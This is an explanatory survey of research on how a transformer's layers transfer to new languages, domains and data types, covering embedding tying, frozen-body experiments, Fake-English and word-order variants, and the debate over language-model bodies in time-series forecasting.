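# How far a transformer's body transfers to new languages and domains, and when its embeddings get in the way

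## Embeddings, body and the ways to test transfer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The standard design is the transformer, a neural network that turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of similar layers, and converts the result into probabilities for the next piece. The first and last steps depend on a particular vocabulary, but the stack of layers between them, called the body, does not. In principle, engineers can therefore reuse a body trained on English for Swahili, or one trained on web pages for court opinions.

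Text is plentiful for a few languages and scarce for most, and training a body from scratch takes a lot of compute, so it matters how much of what a body learns from one source is useful for another. The parts tied to the vocabulary, at the model's input and output, also affect transfer. They can bring useful knowledge along, but they can also hide what the body is able to do or interfere with it.

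### One sentence through a small transformer

Before training starts, developers fit a separate program, the tokeniser, to a sample of text. The tokeniser splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. These numbers are arbitrary labels that the model uses only to look up rows in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token and *d* numbers in each row, where *d* is the width of the model. Row 5 is the vector for "thanks". Training sets the values in this table along with every other weight.

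That vector is the same wherever "thanks" appears in the sentence, so the model needs another source of information about word order. In the simplest scheme, a second table holds one learned vector per position, and the model adds the matching position vector to each token's vector. Other models build the distance between tokens into the attention computation instead. Position embeddings do not depend on the vocabulary, but a learned table of them can pick up the word order of the source language. Anyone who moves a body to a new language therefore has to decide whether to treat them as part of the body or part of the embeddings.

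The four vectors now enter the body. Each of its blocks contains an attention layer, which adds to every position a weighted sum of information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer, a small network that transforms each position's vector separately. A block's input and output vectors both have width *d*, so designers can stack a dozen blocks or a hundred. No weight in any block is tied to a token number. After the last block, the output head multiplies the final vector by a second matrix with one column per token, which yields one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In a well-trained model, "fish" should get a sizeable probability.

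So a change of vocabulary forces a change of tokeniser, embedding matrix and output matrix, and of nothing else.

Many models use one table for both input and output, with the embedding matrix transposed to serve as the output matrix. This is called tying the embeddings. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2, BERT and Gemma tie their embeddings, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 do not, and the Qwen3 family ties them up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. A tied table is a compromise between the two roles that favors the output. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a linear map between the tables of tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model. The tied table was closer to the untied model's output table (mean cosine similarity 0.72) than to its input table (0.53), apparently because the learning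 signal from the output side is much stronger early in training.

In transfer experiments, replacing the input vectors of a tied model also changes its output scores. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which adapts models of the GPT-2 design by training only their token table, points out that this update changes both how the model takes in tokens and how it scores them.

### How much of a model is embeddings

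Most of the parameters in a small multilingual model are in its embeddings. *DEPT* (Iacob, Sani and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training one body on many data sources, uses a vocabulary of 250,112 tokens at width 768, so the embedding table has about 192 million parameters. In the body, an attention layer has four matrices of size *d* × *d*, and a feed-forward layer with a hidden width of 4*d* has two matrices of 4*d*² parameters each, so a block has about 12*d*² parameters. Twelve blocks at width 768 have about 85 million, close to the 86.4 million that the paper reports. Embeddings therefore make up 69% of the model's 278 million parameters, even though the input and output share one table. Without this tying, the model would need a second table of the same size.

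The embedding table's share of the parameters falls as models grow, because the table grows in proportion to the width and each block in proportion to the square of the width. In the same group's larger model, with 24 blocks at width 2,048, the table has 512 million parameters and the body 1.2 billion. A smaller vocabulary also reduces the share. With 50,257 tokens at width 768, the table shrinks to 38.6 million parameters. These proportions matter when interpreting experiments on small models. Discarding the embeddings of the 278-million-parameter model removes more than two thirds of its trained parameters, while doing the same to a large model with a modest vocabulary removes a much smaller share.

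### Perplexity

Most of the experiments report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text it has not trained on. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it) ),

that is, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly over k options has a perplexity of k.

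The chapter *N-gram Language Models*, from the same textbook, gives an example with a language of three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". Model A gives each colour a probability of 1/3, so its perplexity is 3. Model B has seen a lot of red and assigns 0.8 to red and 0.1 to each of the others. Its average negative log probability is −(4 × log 0.8 + log 0.1)/5 = 0.639, so its perplexity is exp(0.639), or 1.89. If the test text is instead "blue blue blue blue red", model A's perplexity is still 3, but model B's rises to 6.6. Model B's training has made it worse on this text than a model that learned nothing. The same can happen to a real model on out-of-distribution data, meaning text from a language or domain absent from its training.

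Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and a better one does not guarantee better performance on a task.

### Changes of language, domain and data type

"New data" covers at least three situations, and they strain different parts of a model.

A new language has mostly different words, often a different script, and sometimes a different word order. A change of domain, such as from encyclopedia articles to patents, keeps the grammar and most of the vocabulary but changes how often words appear and adds specialist terms. A change of data type replaces ordinary prose with program code, sequences of brackets, or sentences with a part-of-speech tag in place of each word.

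Token counts give a rough idea of the distances. Iacob and colleagues train on sixteen parts of The Pile, a mostly English collection, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Fifteen of the parts use at least 42,957 of those tokens, while the other, a set of generated mathematics problems, uses 11,090. The Swahili portion of their multilingual data uses 170,984 of 250,112 tokens. The bracket sequences in *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) are at the far end, with an entire vocabulary of 128 tokens. Labels in the literature do not always match the three kinds of change. The "domains" of The Pile include GitHub code and the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, so an average over them mixes all three.

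Testing transfer to a new language or domain means finding out both what the body has learned that holds beyond its source data and how the embeddings affect that knowledge on the target data. A single score for the whole model cannot separate the two. Suppose a model with a large multilingual vocabulary has trained only on English. A Greek token is never the right answer, so every training step lowers its score slightly. If the input and output embeddings are tied, the same steps also distort the vector used for that token when it appears in the input. The model's perplexity on Greek will be very high, even though its body might still be a good starting point for Greek.

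### The older belief about shared subwords

Researchers became interested in splitting the model this way because of a puzzling result with multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages with one shared vocabulary. BERT is a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens rather than predicting the next one. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained it further on a labelled task in one language and tested it on the same task in another. It did well, even though its training data didn't mark which sentences were translations of each other.

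Their proposed explanation was that some word pieces, such as numbers and web addresses, occur in all languages. Each of these pieces has only one vector, which has to lie in a space common to all the languages. The pieces that occur near it are drawn towards that space, then their neighbours, until whole languages lie close together. On this account, transfer needs shared word pieces to act as anchors and joint training on several languages to spread their effect.

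Pires and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, but some of their own results fit it poorly. Multilingual BERT's accuracy at recognising names was nearly the same regardless of the share of word pieces that two languages had in common. A model fine-tuned on part-of-speech labels for Urdu, which is written in Arabic script, reached 91% accuracy on Hindi, which is written in Devanagari. From English to Japanese, accuracy was only 49%, which they suspected was due to differences in word order. Within months, *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) tested the hypothesis more directly. It moved every character of the English training text to a different place in Unicode, so that this "Fake-English" shared no characters with any other language, and transfer was barely worse.

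The question of shared subwords is probably still open, though for some years it looked settled. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 bilingual next-token models, with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied only which tokens the two languages shared. They then fine-tuned the models on English examples of XNLI, a task with three possible answers, and tested them in the second language. The English–Spanish model scored 74.6% in Spanish with the natural overlap and 42.7% with none. For Arabic, the scores were 61.3% and 32.9%, the second of which is about what guessing would give. Removing the overlap lowered scores significantly for all six language pairs.

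The two findings concern different kinds of model, and Kallini and colleagues leave open whether longer training would change theirs. Their result also applies only to models that learn both languages together from the start. Without shared tokens, the body of such a model may learn to handle the two languages separately, which it can't do if its training ends before the second language is introduced.

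### Three ways to test transfer

**Freeze the body and learn new embeddings.** Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, designed this test to break both conditions of the older belief. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Train a BERT-style model on English alone.
2. Hold its body fixed and train a new embedding matrix, with a separate vocabulary, on unlabelled text in the second language.
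3. Put the English embeddings back, hold them fixed, and fine-tune the body on a task with English labels.
4. Swap in the new embeddings and run the task in the second language.

One variant also lets the second language learn its own position embeddings. The model never trains on both languages together, and their vocabularies share only a few special symbols, such as the one that marks a hidden word. Everything the model learns about the second language in step 2 must be stored in the embedding table, so if transfer succeeds, computations fitted to English can work for the other language unchanged.

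An embedding table has many parameters and can learn a fair amount without help from a trained body, so the cleanest comparison is with a frozen body of random weights. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a body that needs only slight adjustment may also fail.

**Reset the embeddings and train everything.** The researcher replaces the embeddings with random values and trains the whole model on the target. Between the two training stages, Fittschen and colleagues also discard the output head and tokeniser and restart the optimiser, so even a donor (a model that supplies a trained body) first trained on English meets a new vocabulary when it continues in English. They compare it with a model whose body starts from random values. If the model with the donor's body learns faster or ends up better, the body must be the cause.

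The reset test measures how good a starting point the body is. It does not show whether the body's original computations survive, because all the weights can change. It also does not show whether the gain comes from something specific, such as induction circuits, which copy repeated patterns, or just from weights that are easier to train than random ones. Iacob and colleagues use the same reset to compare bodies with different training histories. This shows which history is better, but measuring how much any of them helps would require an untrained body as the baseline.

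**Continued pretraining** keeps both the body and the embeddings and trains them further on next-token prediction with new or broader data, usually for less time than the original pretraining. The source and target must use the same vocabulary. This test is the closest to what a practitioner would do, but because both parts carry over, its result alone doesn't separate the body's effect from that of the embeddings.

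Comparing a run that keeps the old embeddings with a reset run from the same model gives a rough estimate of the effect of keeping them. The estimate is rough because the body and embeddings were trained together, so a reset removes the fit between them as well as the knowledge stored in the embeddings. The runs may also differ in other ways. For example, Iacob and colleagues start their kept runs at half the maximum learning rate of their reset runs, for the sensible reason that trained embeddings need less change.

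## Experiments that freeze the body and learn new embeddings

Artetxe and colleagues trained one body on English, froze it, and fitted a new embedding matrix to it for each of fourteen other languages. They compared the result with three kinds of model built on the same BERT architecture. The first kind learned English and one other language together from the start. The second learned all fifteen languages together, as in multilingual BERT. The third used static word vectors, an older technique that aligns the vocabularies before the body is trained.

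Every model was then fine-tuned on English labels and tested in the other languages. One test was XNLI, the task with three possible answers. Another was XQuAD, for which Artetxe and colleagues had 240 English paragraphs and 1,190 questions professionally translated into ten languages. In XQuAD, a model has to mark the words in the paragraph that answer the question, and its F1 score measures how much those words overlap with the correct answer. The averages below include English.

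| Model | XNLI accuracy | XQuAD F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped static word vectors | 60.1 | 39.5 |
| Frozen English body, new token embeddings | 67.8 | 61.1 |
| … plus new position embeddings | 69.1 | 56.8 |
| … plus noise during fine-tuning | 70.0 | 57.8 |
| … plus adapters | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Fifteen languages together, 32,000 tokens | 65.0 | 54.5 |
| Fifteen languages together, 200,000 tokens | 70.5 | 65.7 |
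| Two languages together, separate vocabularies | 71.1 | 67.0 |

With only new token embeddings, the English body came within 3.3 points of the best bilingual models on XNLI. Adding position embeddings and noise cut the gap to 1.1 points. Fine-tuning adjusts the body to English vectors, but the body is then tested on Greek or Thai ones. Artetxe and colleagues therefore added a little noise to the English vectors during fine-tuning, so that the body would depend less on their exact values. This lowered English accuracy from 83.8% to 81.7%.

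Question answering was harder. The basic version scored 61.1, which was 5.9 points below the bilingual models. Adding adapters, small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones and trained on text in the new language, raised the score to 66.8 and closed almost all of that gap. Adapters leave the English weights intact but add new computation inside the body, so only the 61.1 is a score for new embeddings alone.

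Separate position embeddings, which had helped on XNLI, badly hurt XQuAD results for two languages. Turkish scored 16.2 and Hindi 19.3, while the other nine languages averaged 65.5. The same Turkish and Hindi models reached 66.0% and 61.1% on XNLI, so their embeddings had certainly learned something. Artetxe and colleagues don't explain the failure. Both languages usually put the verb at the end, so the new position vectors may no longer have matched the English ones with which the body had learned to mark answers. XNLI requires only a single judgement about a pair of sentences, which probably depends less on exact positions.

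The small differences in the table deserve some caution because each score comes from a single run, with one exception. Learning separate position embeddings sometimes failed to converge for Greek, Thai and Swahili, so Artetxe and colleagues ran it three times for those languages and kept the best result.

In the table, a body trained on all fifteen languages with a shared vocabulary of 32,000 tokens did worse than the English body with 32,000 tokens for each language. Enlarging the shared vocabulary to 200,000 tokens raised the fifteen-language model's scores by 5.5 points on XNLI and 11.2 on XQuAD. A small shared vocabulary leaves each language few tokens of its own, and this seems to have lowered scores more than training the body on every language raised them.

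### Why mapped word vectors did poorly

Static word vectors also start from separate vocabularies, but they averaged only 39.5 on XQuAD. Artetxe and colleagues trained a small model in each language to predict which tokens occur near each other, which gave every token one vector. They then rotated each language's vectors to align with the English ones, using identically spelled words as a guide, and trained an English body on top of the fixed English vectors. At test time they swapped in the other language's rotated vectors.

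The body itself worked well, scoring 84.2 in English, about as high as any model in the comparison. Over the other ten languages it averaged 35, from 58.0 in Spanish down to 19.9 in Chinese. A rotation preserves the distances between a language's tokens, so it can align two vocabularies only as far as they already have the same shape. The procedure also never tests whether the body can use the result. When researchers instead learn embeddings through a frozen body, every wrong guess at a hidden Chinese word sends a correction back through the English layers to the Chinese vectors, so the vectors end up where those layers can use them. Artetxe and colleagues also suspect that mapping between two fixed spaces is too restrictive.

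The old technique scored highest on one task, sorting news stories into four topics, with an average of 82.3%. A few keywords are probably enough to do this, so success on the task is weak evidence about the body.

### Meaning, grammar and a telling control

Artetxe and colleagues wanted to see what kind of knowledge the body carries over, but the diagnostic tests they needed existed only in English, so they reversed the direction of transfer. For each of ten other languages, they trained a body on three million sentences and then learned English embeddings for it from three million English sentences.

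In a test of meaning, the models had to judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The transferred models did about as well as a model trained on English throughout, but that model scored only 59.1% where guessing gives 50%, so transfer had little room to lower the score. In a test of grammar, the models had to choose between sentences such as "the keys near the door are old" and "the keys near the door is old". The English model chose correctly 86.5% of the time and the transferred ones 62.7% on average. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that abstractions about syntax are harder to transfer than those about meaning.

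Their detailed results allow a different reading. They also learned new *English* embeddings for an English body, so the language did not change. Accuracy on agreement fell from 86.5% to 58.2%. Nine of the ten foreign bodies scored higher, with Russian the best at 73.6%. With a relative clause between subject and verb, the re-embedded English model dropped from 91.6% to 49.9%, no better than guessing. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from fitting new embeddings to a frozen body with limited data. It is hard to tell from this test how much English grammar a Russian or Turkish body lacks, because an English body also fails it.

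### Smaller budgets and unfrozen bodies

Ke Tran of Amazon was working on the same problem at the same time with a single graphics card. Tran (2020), in *From English to Foreign Languages*, found that a random start for the new embeddings works badly. The alternative was to begin each foreign token as a weighted average of English ones:

new vector *i* = Σ α(*i*, *j*) × English vector *j*,

where the weights α add up to one and are mostly zero. They come from a word alignment of translated text, or from static word vectors that someone has already mapped between the two languages. The Hindi token for "water" thus starts out close to the English vector for "water". Tran then trained the embeddings and the body together on text in both languages.

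With this start, the models averaged 70.0% on XNLI over six languages, compared with 59.7% when they started from random embeddings. On parsing, where a model has to work out which word each word depends on, random embeddings lowered the score from 48.8 to 37.2, and the Hindi score from 38.6 to 13.4.

Tran's results conflict less with those of Artetxe and colleagues than they appear to. Artetxe and colleagues trained each new language for 250,000 steps on 64 TPU chips, while Tran trained for 120,000 steps on one GPU, with English making up half of every batch. Tran also let the transformer's body change while the new embeddings were still close to random, so the experiment did not test a frozen body. Starting from random embeddings made transfer slow, but the English body still helped. Even with that start, Tran's models roughly matched a bilingual BERT that Tran trained from scratch for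 about nineteen times as many steps (59.7% against 60.8% on XNLI), and they beat it at parsing by 6.9 points.

Chi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Lingual Language Model Meta-Pretraining*, separated the contributions of body and embeddings more cleanly. They started with RoBERTa, an English model of the BERT type, gave it a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, and trained it on Wikipedia text in 94 languages for 200,000 steps. They copied RoBERTa's vectors for the tokens that the two vocabularies shared, which made up only a small part of the embedding table, and initialized the rest at random. XQuAD, MLQA and TyDiQA are question-answering tasks, and PAWS-X tests whether two sentences are paraphrases.

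| What the model inherits | XQuAD | MLQA | TyDiQA | XNLI | PAWS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.3 | 39.9 | 26.8 | 57.9 | 77.8 |
| Body only | 43.5 | 38.0 | 28.4 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| Matching embeddings only | 46.8 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 55.7 | 77.9 |
| Both, with the body frozen | 45.2 | 41.1 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 81.7 |
| Both, updating everything | 57.9 | 51.5 | 39.7 | 64.6 | 83.2 |

The frozen English body beat training from scratch on three of five tasks, though updating everything was better on all five. More surprisingly, the English body without any of its old embeddings was a worse start than random weights on four of the tasks, even though all its weights could adapt. The matching embeddings alone hardly helped either, but the body and matching embeddings together added between 5 and 13 points. A minority of familiar vectors was apparently enough to keep the body's computations usable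 while the model learned the other vectors. With no familiar vectors, a run of this length was too short for the body to become an advantage.

Copied vectors can help even when they come from unrelated words. Gogoulou, Ekgren and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Monolingual Models*, transferred Swedish, Dutch, Finnish and Arabic BERTs to English by matching tokens on frequency alone, so the fifth most frequent English token got the vector of the fifth most frequent Swedish one. They then trained all the weights for one pass over English Wikipedia. On GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, the transferred models averaged between 75.5 and 77.9, while a model given the same English training from random weights averaged 73.0. The source language's similarity to English made no visible difference, since Finnish did slightly better than Dutch.

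The transferred models had already gone through a full training run, so they did not save compute overall. Their results do show that a body from another language can be a better starting point than random weights. As in Artetxe and colleagues' experiments, scores improved on a test of word meaning (from 56.7% to around 60%) but barely changed on a test of sentence structure. Embeddings could also cancel the benefit. When Gogoulou and colleagues trained the Finnish model on English but kept its Finnish vocabulary, its average score was 68.5, lower than that of the model trained from scratch. With an English vocabulary, it averaged 76.3.

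### Frozen language bodies on images, bits and proteins

None of these language experiments included a frozen body of random weights as a control. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) included one in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, but they tested it on data other than language.

"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" took GPT-2, a next-token model trained on English text, and froze its attention and feed-forward layers. It replaced the token embeddings with one small linear layer that converts the new data to the model's width. For example, this layer turns a square of sixteen pixels into one vector. The paper trained this layer, an output layer, the position embeddings and the layer-norm parameters, which rescale and shift the vectors inside each block. Together these make up about 0.1% of the model. Information can still move between positions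 only through attention weights learned from English.

The models had seven tasks: recall strings of bits, combine two bit strings, work out nested list operations (ListOps), recognise handwritten digits, classify small colour photographs, classify the same photographs in grey, reading them one pixel at a time, and sort proteins into 1,195 types of fold. The frozen GPT-2 beat a frozen random body on six tasks, and both solved the seventh perfectly. GPT-2 scored 68.2% on the colour photographs and 12.7% on the proteins, while the random body scored 61.7% and 9.3%.

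Lu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2's advantage came only from the scale of its weights, using random weights with the same mean and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. These weights recovered at least half of the advantage on four tasks, including all of it on bit recall. On both photograph tasks, they did worse than ordinary random weights. Something beyond scale therefore carries over to images, while scale explains a good part of the benefit on the other tasks.

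Lu and colleagues also showed that the choice of which parts to train around a frozen body can greatly affect the results. When they trained only the output layer on ListOps, the language-trained body scored 33% and the random one 17%. When they also trained the layer-norm parameters, using the first six blocks, the scores were 38% and 35%, which narrowed the gap from 16 points to 3.

The claim that the frozen GPT-2 performed about as well as transformers trained in full on each task drew the most attention. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that this result was an artefact of the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate, 0.001, for nearly all their tasks, and it happened to lie just below the point at which fully trained models collapse. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four of the tasks,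 with three runs each. They also fixed the ListOps data, because the original code had truncated long sequences and dropped the closing brackets.

| Accuracy (%) | ListOps | Digits | Colour photographs | Photographs by pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, language-trained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Trained in full, random start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
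| Trained in full, language-trained start | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Training all the weights beat freezing the body on every task, mostly by a wide margin. But when both bodies were frozen, the language-trained one beat the random one on all four tasks, and by 10.5 points on the photographs read pixel by pixel. So English text teaches a transformer something useful for images. When all the weights are trained, most of that advantage disappears, except on the pixel task.

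### The dispute over time series

Since 2024, much of the debate about frozen language-model bodies has moved to forecasting electricity loads, road traffic or temperatures. The usual method cuts a series of numbers into short patches and projects each patch to the model's width, much as Lu and colleagues did with pixels. Most of the bodies come from models trained to predict the next token.

In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three popular forecasters of this kind against simplified versions that either removed the language model or replaced it with one attention layer or one small transformer block. Over 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one simplified version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for one forecaster, 22 for another and 19 for the third. These counts somewhat favor the simplified versions,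 because each original was compared with three of them. The difference in training time is harder to dispute. On weather data, one forecaster needed 3,003 minutes of training, while its simplified versions needed about two.

This shows that the forecasters did not need a language model. The random control is again the better test of the separate question of whether language training gave the body anything useful for numbers. Tan and colleagues ran it on one forecaster with eight datasets. They stress that random weights trained from scratch did best most often. When both bodies were frozen, however, the language-trained one had lower error than the random one on every dataset except the one on influenza. Rothermel and colleagues found the same order, but the differences here were mostly around 1 or 2 percent.

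Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, replied that such tests were too small. They trained GPT-2-based forecasters on 55 datasets together, then tested them on ten of these and seven held-out datasets. A frozen language-trained body had a lower squared error than a frozen random one on all 17. On the held-out NASDAQ share data, the error was 0.735 with the language-trained body and 1.955 with the random one.

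Their results also show a weakness in the random control. On all 17 datasets, average absolute error was lower with no body than with a frozen random one. Random layers scramble their input, and the trainable parts have to undo this, so a trained body can beat a random one just by scrambling the input less. Removing the body is a tougher comparison, and the language-trained body still did better than no body on 12 of the 17 datasets, mainly those whose statistics shift over time. Qiu and colleagues also fed the model written descriptions of each dataset, and accuracy fell when they left these out. Some of the gain may therefore come from GPT-2 processing English, which it was trained to do.

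In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Time-Series Forecasting*, Kumavat, Brunner and Flouris (2026) found that a frozen GPT-2 beat a frozen copy with random weights on data containing no text. On weather data the error was 1.259 against 2.050, on a scale where 1 is the typical error of repeating the previous season. On one of the electricity datasets, freezing also beat full training, with an error of 0.386 against 1.011. This evidence is thin, because each score rests on one random seed and a single forecast of 48 steps, and repeating the last value on that electricity dataset would have scored 0.388. Kumavat and colleagues argue that the gain cannot come from easier optimisation, because the body is frozen, but they did not test whether it came from better-scaled weights, which Lu and colleagues showed help a frozen body too.

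When the body can also be trained, it is unclear whether language training improves the final forecast or only helps the model reach it sooner. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) reports that models with random starting weights level off while language-trained ones keep improving. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports that language-trained models have a large early lead, but that errors are similar by step 4,096. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls the evidence mixed and rightly warns that removing the language model while also changing the encoder, the preprocessing or the tuning budget tests a different system.

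### What new embeddings and foreign text could explain

The language experiments lack this kind of control, which matters more there because they train far more parameters. An embedding table of 32,000 tokens at width 768 has 24.6 million trainable parameters, over two hundred times as many as Lu and colleagues trained around their frozen GPT-2. Artetxe and colleagues trained such a table for 250,000 steps in each new language, as many steps as they used to train the whole English model. The bilingual models they compared against had 250,000 steps for both languages together. The comparison therefore shows that the method works, but the two approaches did not get equal training.

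With so much training, the method could succeed simply by placing each foreign token near its English counterparts in the new embedding table. The body would then process a Greek sentence as oddly ordered English. Tran's results suggest that this would work fairly well, since averages of English vectors were such good starting embeddings. It would also fit the weaker scores on question answering, where word order and structure matter more. The body's English computations would still be useful on Greek input, but they would not need to capture language in general. Artetxe and colleagues left open whether joint training on several languages also amounts to matching up words. Some later methods reset the embeddings repeatedly during pretraining so that the body can adapt to new ones sooner, and engineers use embedding-only training to extend models that are already multilingual.

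Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer reported in 2022 that the standard English training corpora contain text in other languages. It makes up less than one percent, but in a large corpus that can mean hundreds of millions of tokens. They also found that English models do better in a language the more of it their training data contained. This is also a problem for experiments that freeze an "English" body and learn embeddings for a language such as French, because if the body was trained on some French, the experiment doesn't cleanly test what a model can learn from English alone.

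Foreign text in the pretraining data probably matters less for Artetxe and colleagues, who trained on Wikipedia, than for experiments with RoBERTa, which was trained on much more text. Tran's models scored about three points higher on XNLI when they started from RoBERTa instead of BERT, which could be because RoBERTa had learned English better or because its training data contained more foreign text. Similarly, Gogoulou and colleagues got better English results from an Arabic model trained on 77 gigabytes of text than from one trained on 23, but nobody knows how much English either dataset contained. This concern doesn't apply to the experiments with photographs, because GPT-2 was trained only on text, or to languages invented after the body's training ended.

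## Experiments on artificial variants of a language

Invented languages help with stray foreign text, and they also help isolate the cause of poor transfer. Greek differs from English in vocabulary, script and word order, so when a model transfers badly from English to Greek, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible. Researchers therefore take English text and change one property, such as the numbers that stand for its tokens or the order of its words. The copy keeps the meaning and topics of the original, so if transfer to it fails, the changed property is the likely cause.

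The simplest copy of a language changes only the token numbers. For example, if a vocabulary has 2,048 entries, adding 2,048 to every token number gives each token a new row in the embedding table. Fake-English is a copy of this kind, and some papers call such copies clones.

### New tokens and new word order in BERT

The Fake-English test in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* used small bilingual BERTs that paired English with Spanish, Hindi or Russian. Removing all overlap lowered XNLI accuracy from 72.3% to 70.9% in Spanish, from 60.1% to 59.6% in Hindi and from 66.4% to 65.7% in Russian. Word order mattered much more. Randomly swapping words within the pretraining sentences lowered accuracy to as low as 62.5% in Spanish and 43.1% in Hindi. Replacing the target text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies left the models little better than guessing.

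Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, looked for the features of BERT that make it multilingual. They shrank it to fewer than a million parameters and trained it on an easy-to-read New Testament in English and Fake-English, which took under 40 minutes per model. Their multilinguality score measures how often the model's vectors match a word or sentence with its exact counterpart in the other language. The unmodified model scored 0.70. Giving each language its own position embeddings lowered the score to 0.30. It fell to 0.12 when they also gave each language its own special tokens and stopped replacing some hidden tokens with random ones from either language during training.

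Reversing every Fake-English sentence brought the score down to 0.01, even though the model predicted held-out text as well as before (perplexity 209 against 217). Dufter and Schütze suspect that words and positions conflict, because the first word of an English sentence corresponds to the last word of the reversed one, whose position depends on the sentence's length. They confirmed the effect in a full-sized BERT trained on real English, German and Hindi. Reversing the German text reduced German accuracy on XNLI from 57% to 41% and left Hindi unaffected.

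In *When is BERT Multilingual?*, Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021) extended the method to copies of English, French, Arabic and Hindi. For each language, they trained a model on the original and its copy, fine-tuned it on a task in the original and tested it on the copy. The table shows how many points lower it scored than the same model fine-tuned on the copy.

| Change in the copy | XNLI | Recognising names | Parts of speech |
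|---|---|---|---|
| New script, so no shared tokens | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Word order of another language | 0.9 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Random word order | 3.6 | 26.3 | 11.2 |
| Reversed word order | 10.2 | 49.1 | 30.2 |

A new script alone did very little harm, in line with the earlier result, but combining it with a new word order could do a lot. For English on XNLI, a new script lowered the score by 2 points, reversing the word order lowered it by 3, and doing both lowered it by 19. Apparently, the model had used shared tokens to work out which words corresponded, and without them it had to rely on word order. In a more realistic test, where English was given French word order, adding the new script lowered the score by only a further 1 to 6 points. But French word order is close to English, so the loss might be larger for a more distant language.

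Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well the two embedding tables lined up. For each token in the original, they found the nearest vector in the copy's table and checked whether it belonged to that token's counterpart. The share of correct matches had a rank correlation with transfer of 0.94 for XNLI, 0.93 for names and 0.89 for parts of speech. These figures come from only a handful of variants, and they don't establish whether alignment causes transfer or similar word order produces both.

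### One sentence changed in two ways

Japanese puts the verb last, so in Japanese word order "the dog chased the cat" becomes "the dog the cat chased". Every token still has the right vector, so the embedding table doesn't need to change, but the body has to learn the new order. If one of its attention heads finds the object by attending to the right of the verb, it now has to attend to the left.

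Another variant keeps English word order but permutes the identities of the tokens, so that "the dog chased the cat" becomes "seven under lemon seven slowly". The grammar is unchanged, and the body could process the sentence as well as it processes English if it received the right vectors. Only the embeddings need to be relearned. For example, the row for "under" has to take on the values that the row for "dog" used to have.

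Moving the embedding rows to their new places would repair this model at once, but training cannot swap rows. It changes a vector slightly each time its token occurs, so the vectors for common words improve quickly and those for rare words hardly change. If the body is also trained, useful computations in it may be overwritten before the vectors have adapted. Resetting the embeddings has a similar effect, except that it destroys the old vectors instead of misplacing them.

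### Recovering word order and recovering embeddings

Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022), in *Oolong*, compared these kinds of damage in RoBERTa, a model that was already pretrained, using the nine English tasks of GLUE. For the word-order tests, they reversed or shuffled all the words in each sentence, or parsed it and rearranged its noun and verb phrases to follow the patterns of French or Japanese. For the embedding tests, they left the sentences unchanged and either shuffled the rows of the embedding table or replaced them with random values.

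Each model was then either fine-tuned directly on the altered tasks or first pretrained further on 15 million tokens of altered Wikipedia text, about as much text as a standard web collection contains in Yiddish. No weights were frozen. The table gives averages over the nine tasks, calculated from the paper's detailed scores, some of which are accuracies and others correlations.

| Change | Fine-tuning only | With continued pretraining |
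|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| French word order | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Japanese word order | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Reversed word order | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Random word order | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Embeddings reset | 0.50 | 0.66 |

After continued pretraining, the models with French or Japanese word order were within two points of the original. The model with reset embeddings was still 14 points below the original and well below the model trained on randomly ordered words. The model with shuffled embedding rows scored about the same as the one with reset embeddings. Wu and colleagues write that shuffling did less harm with fine-tuning alone, though the columns in that part of their detailed results seem to be mislabelled. DeBERTa, which is a similar English model, and the multilingual XLM-R showed the same pattern.

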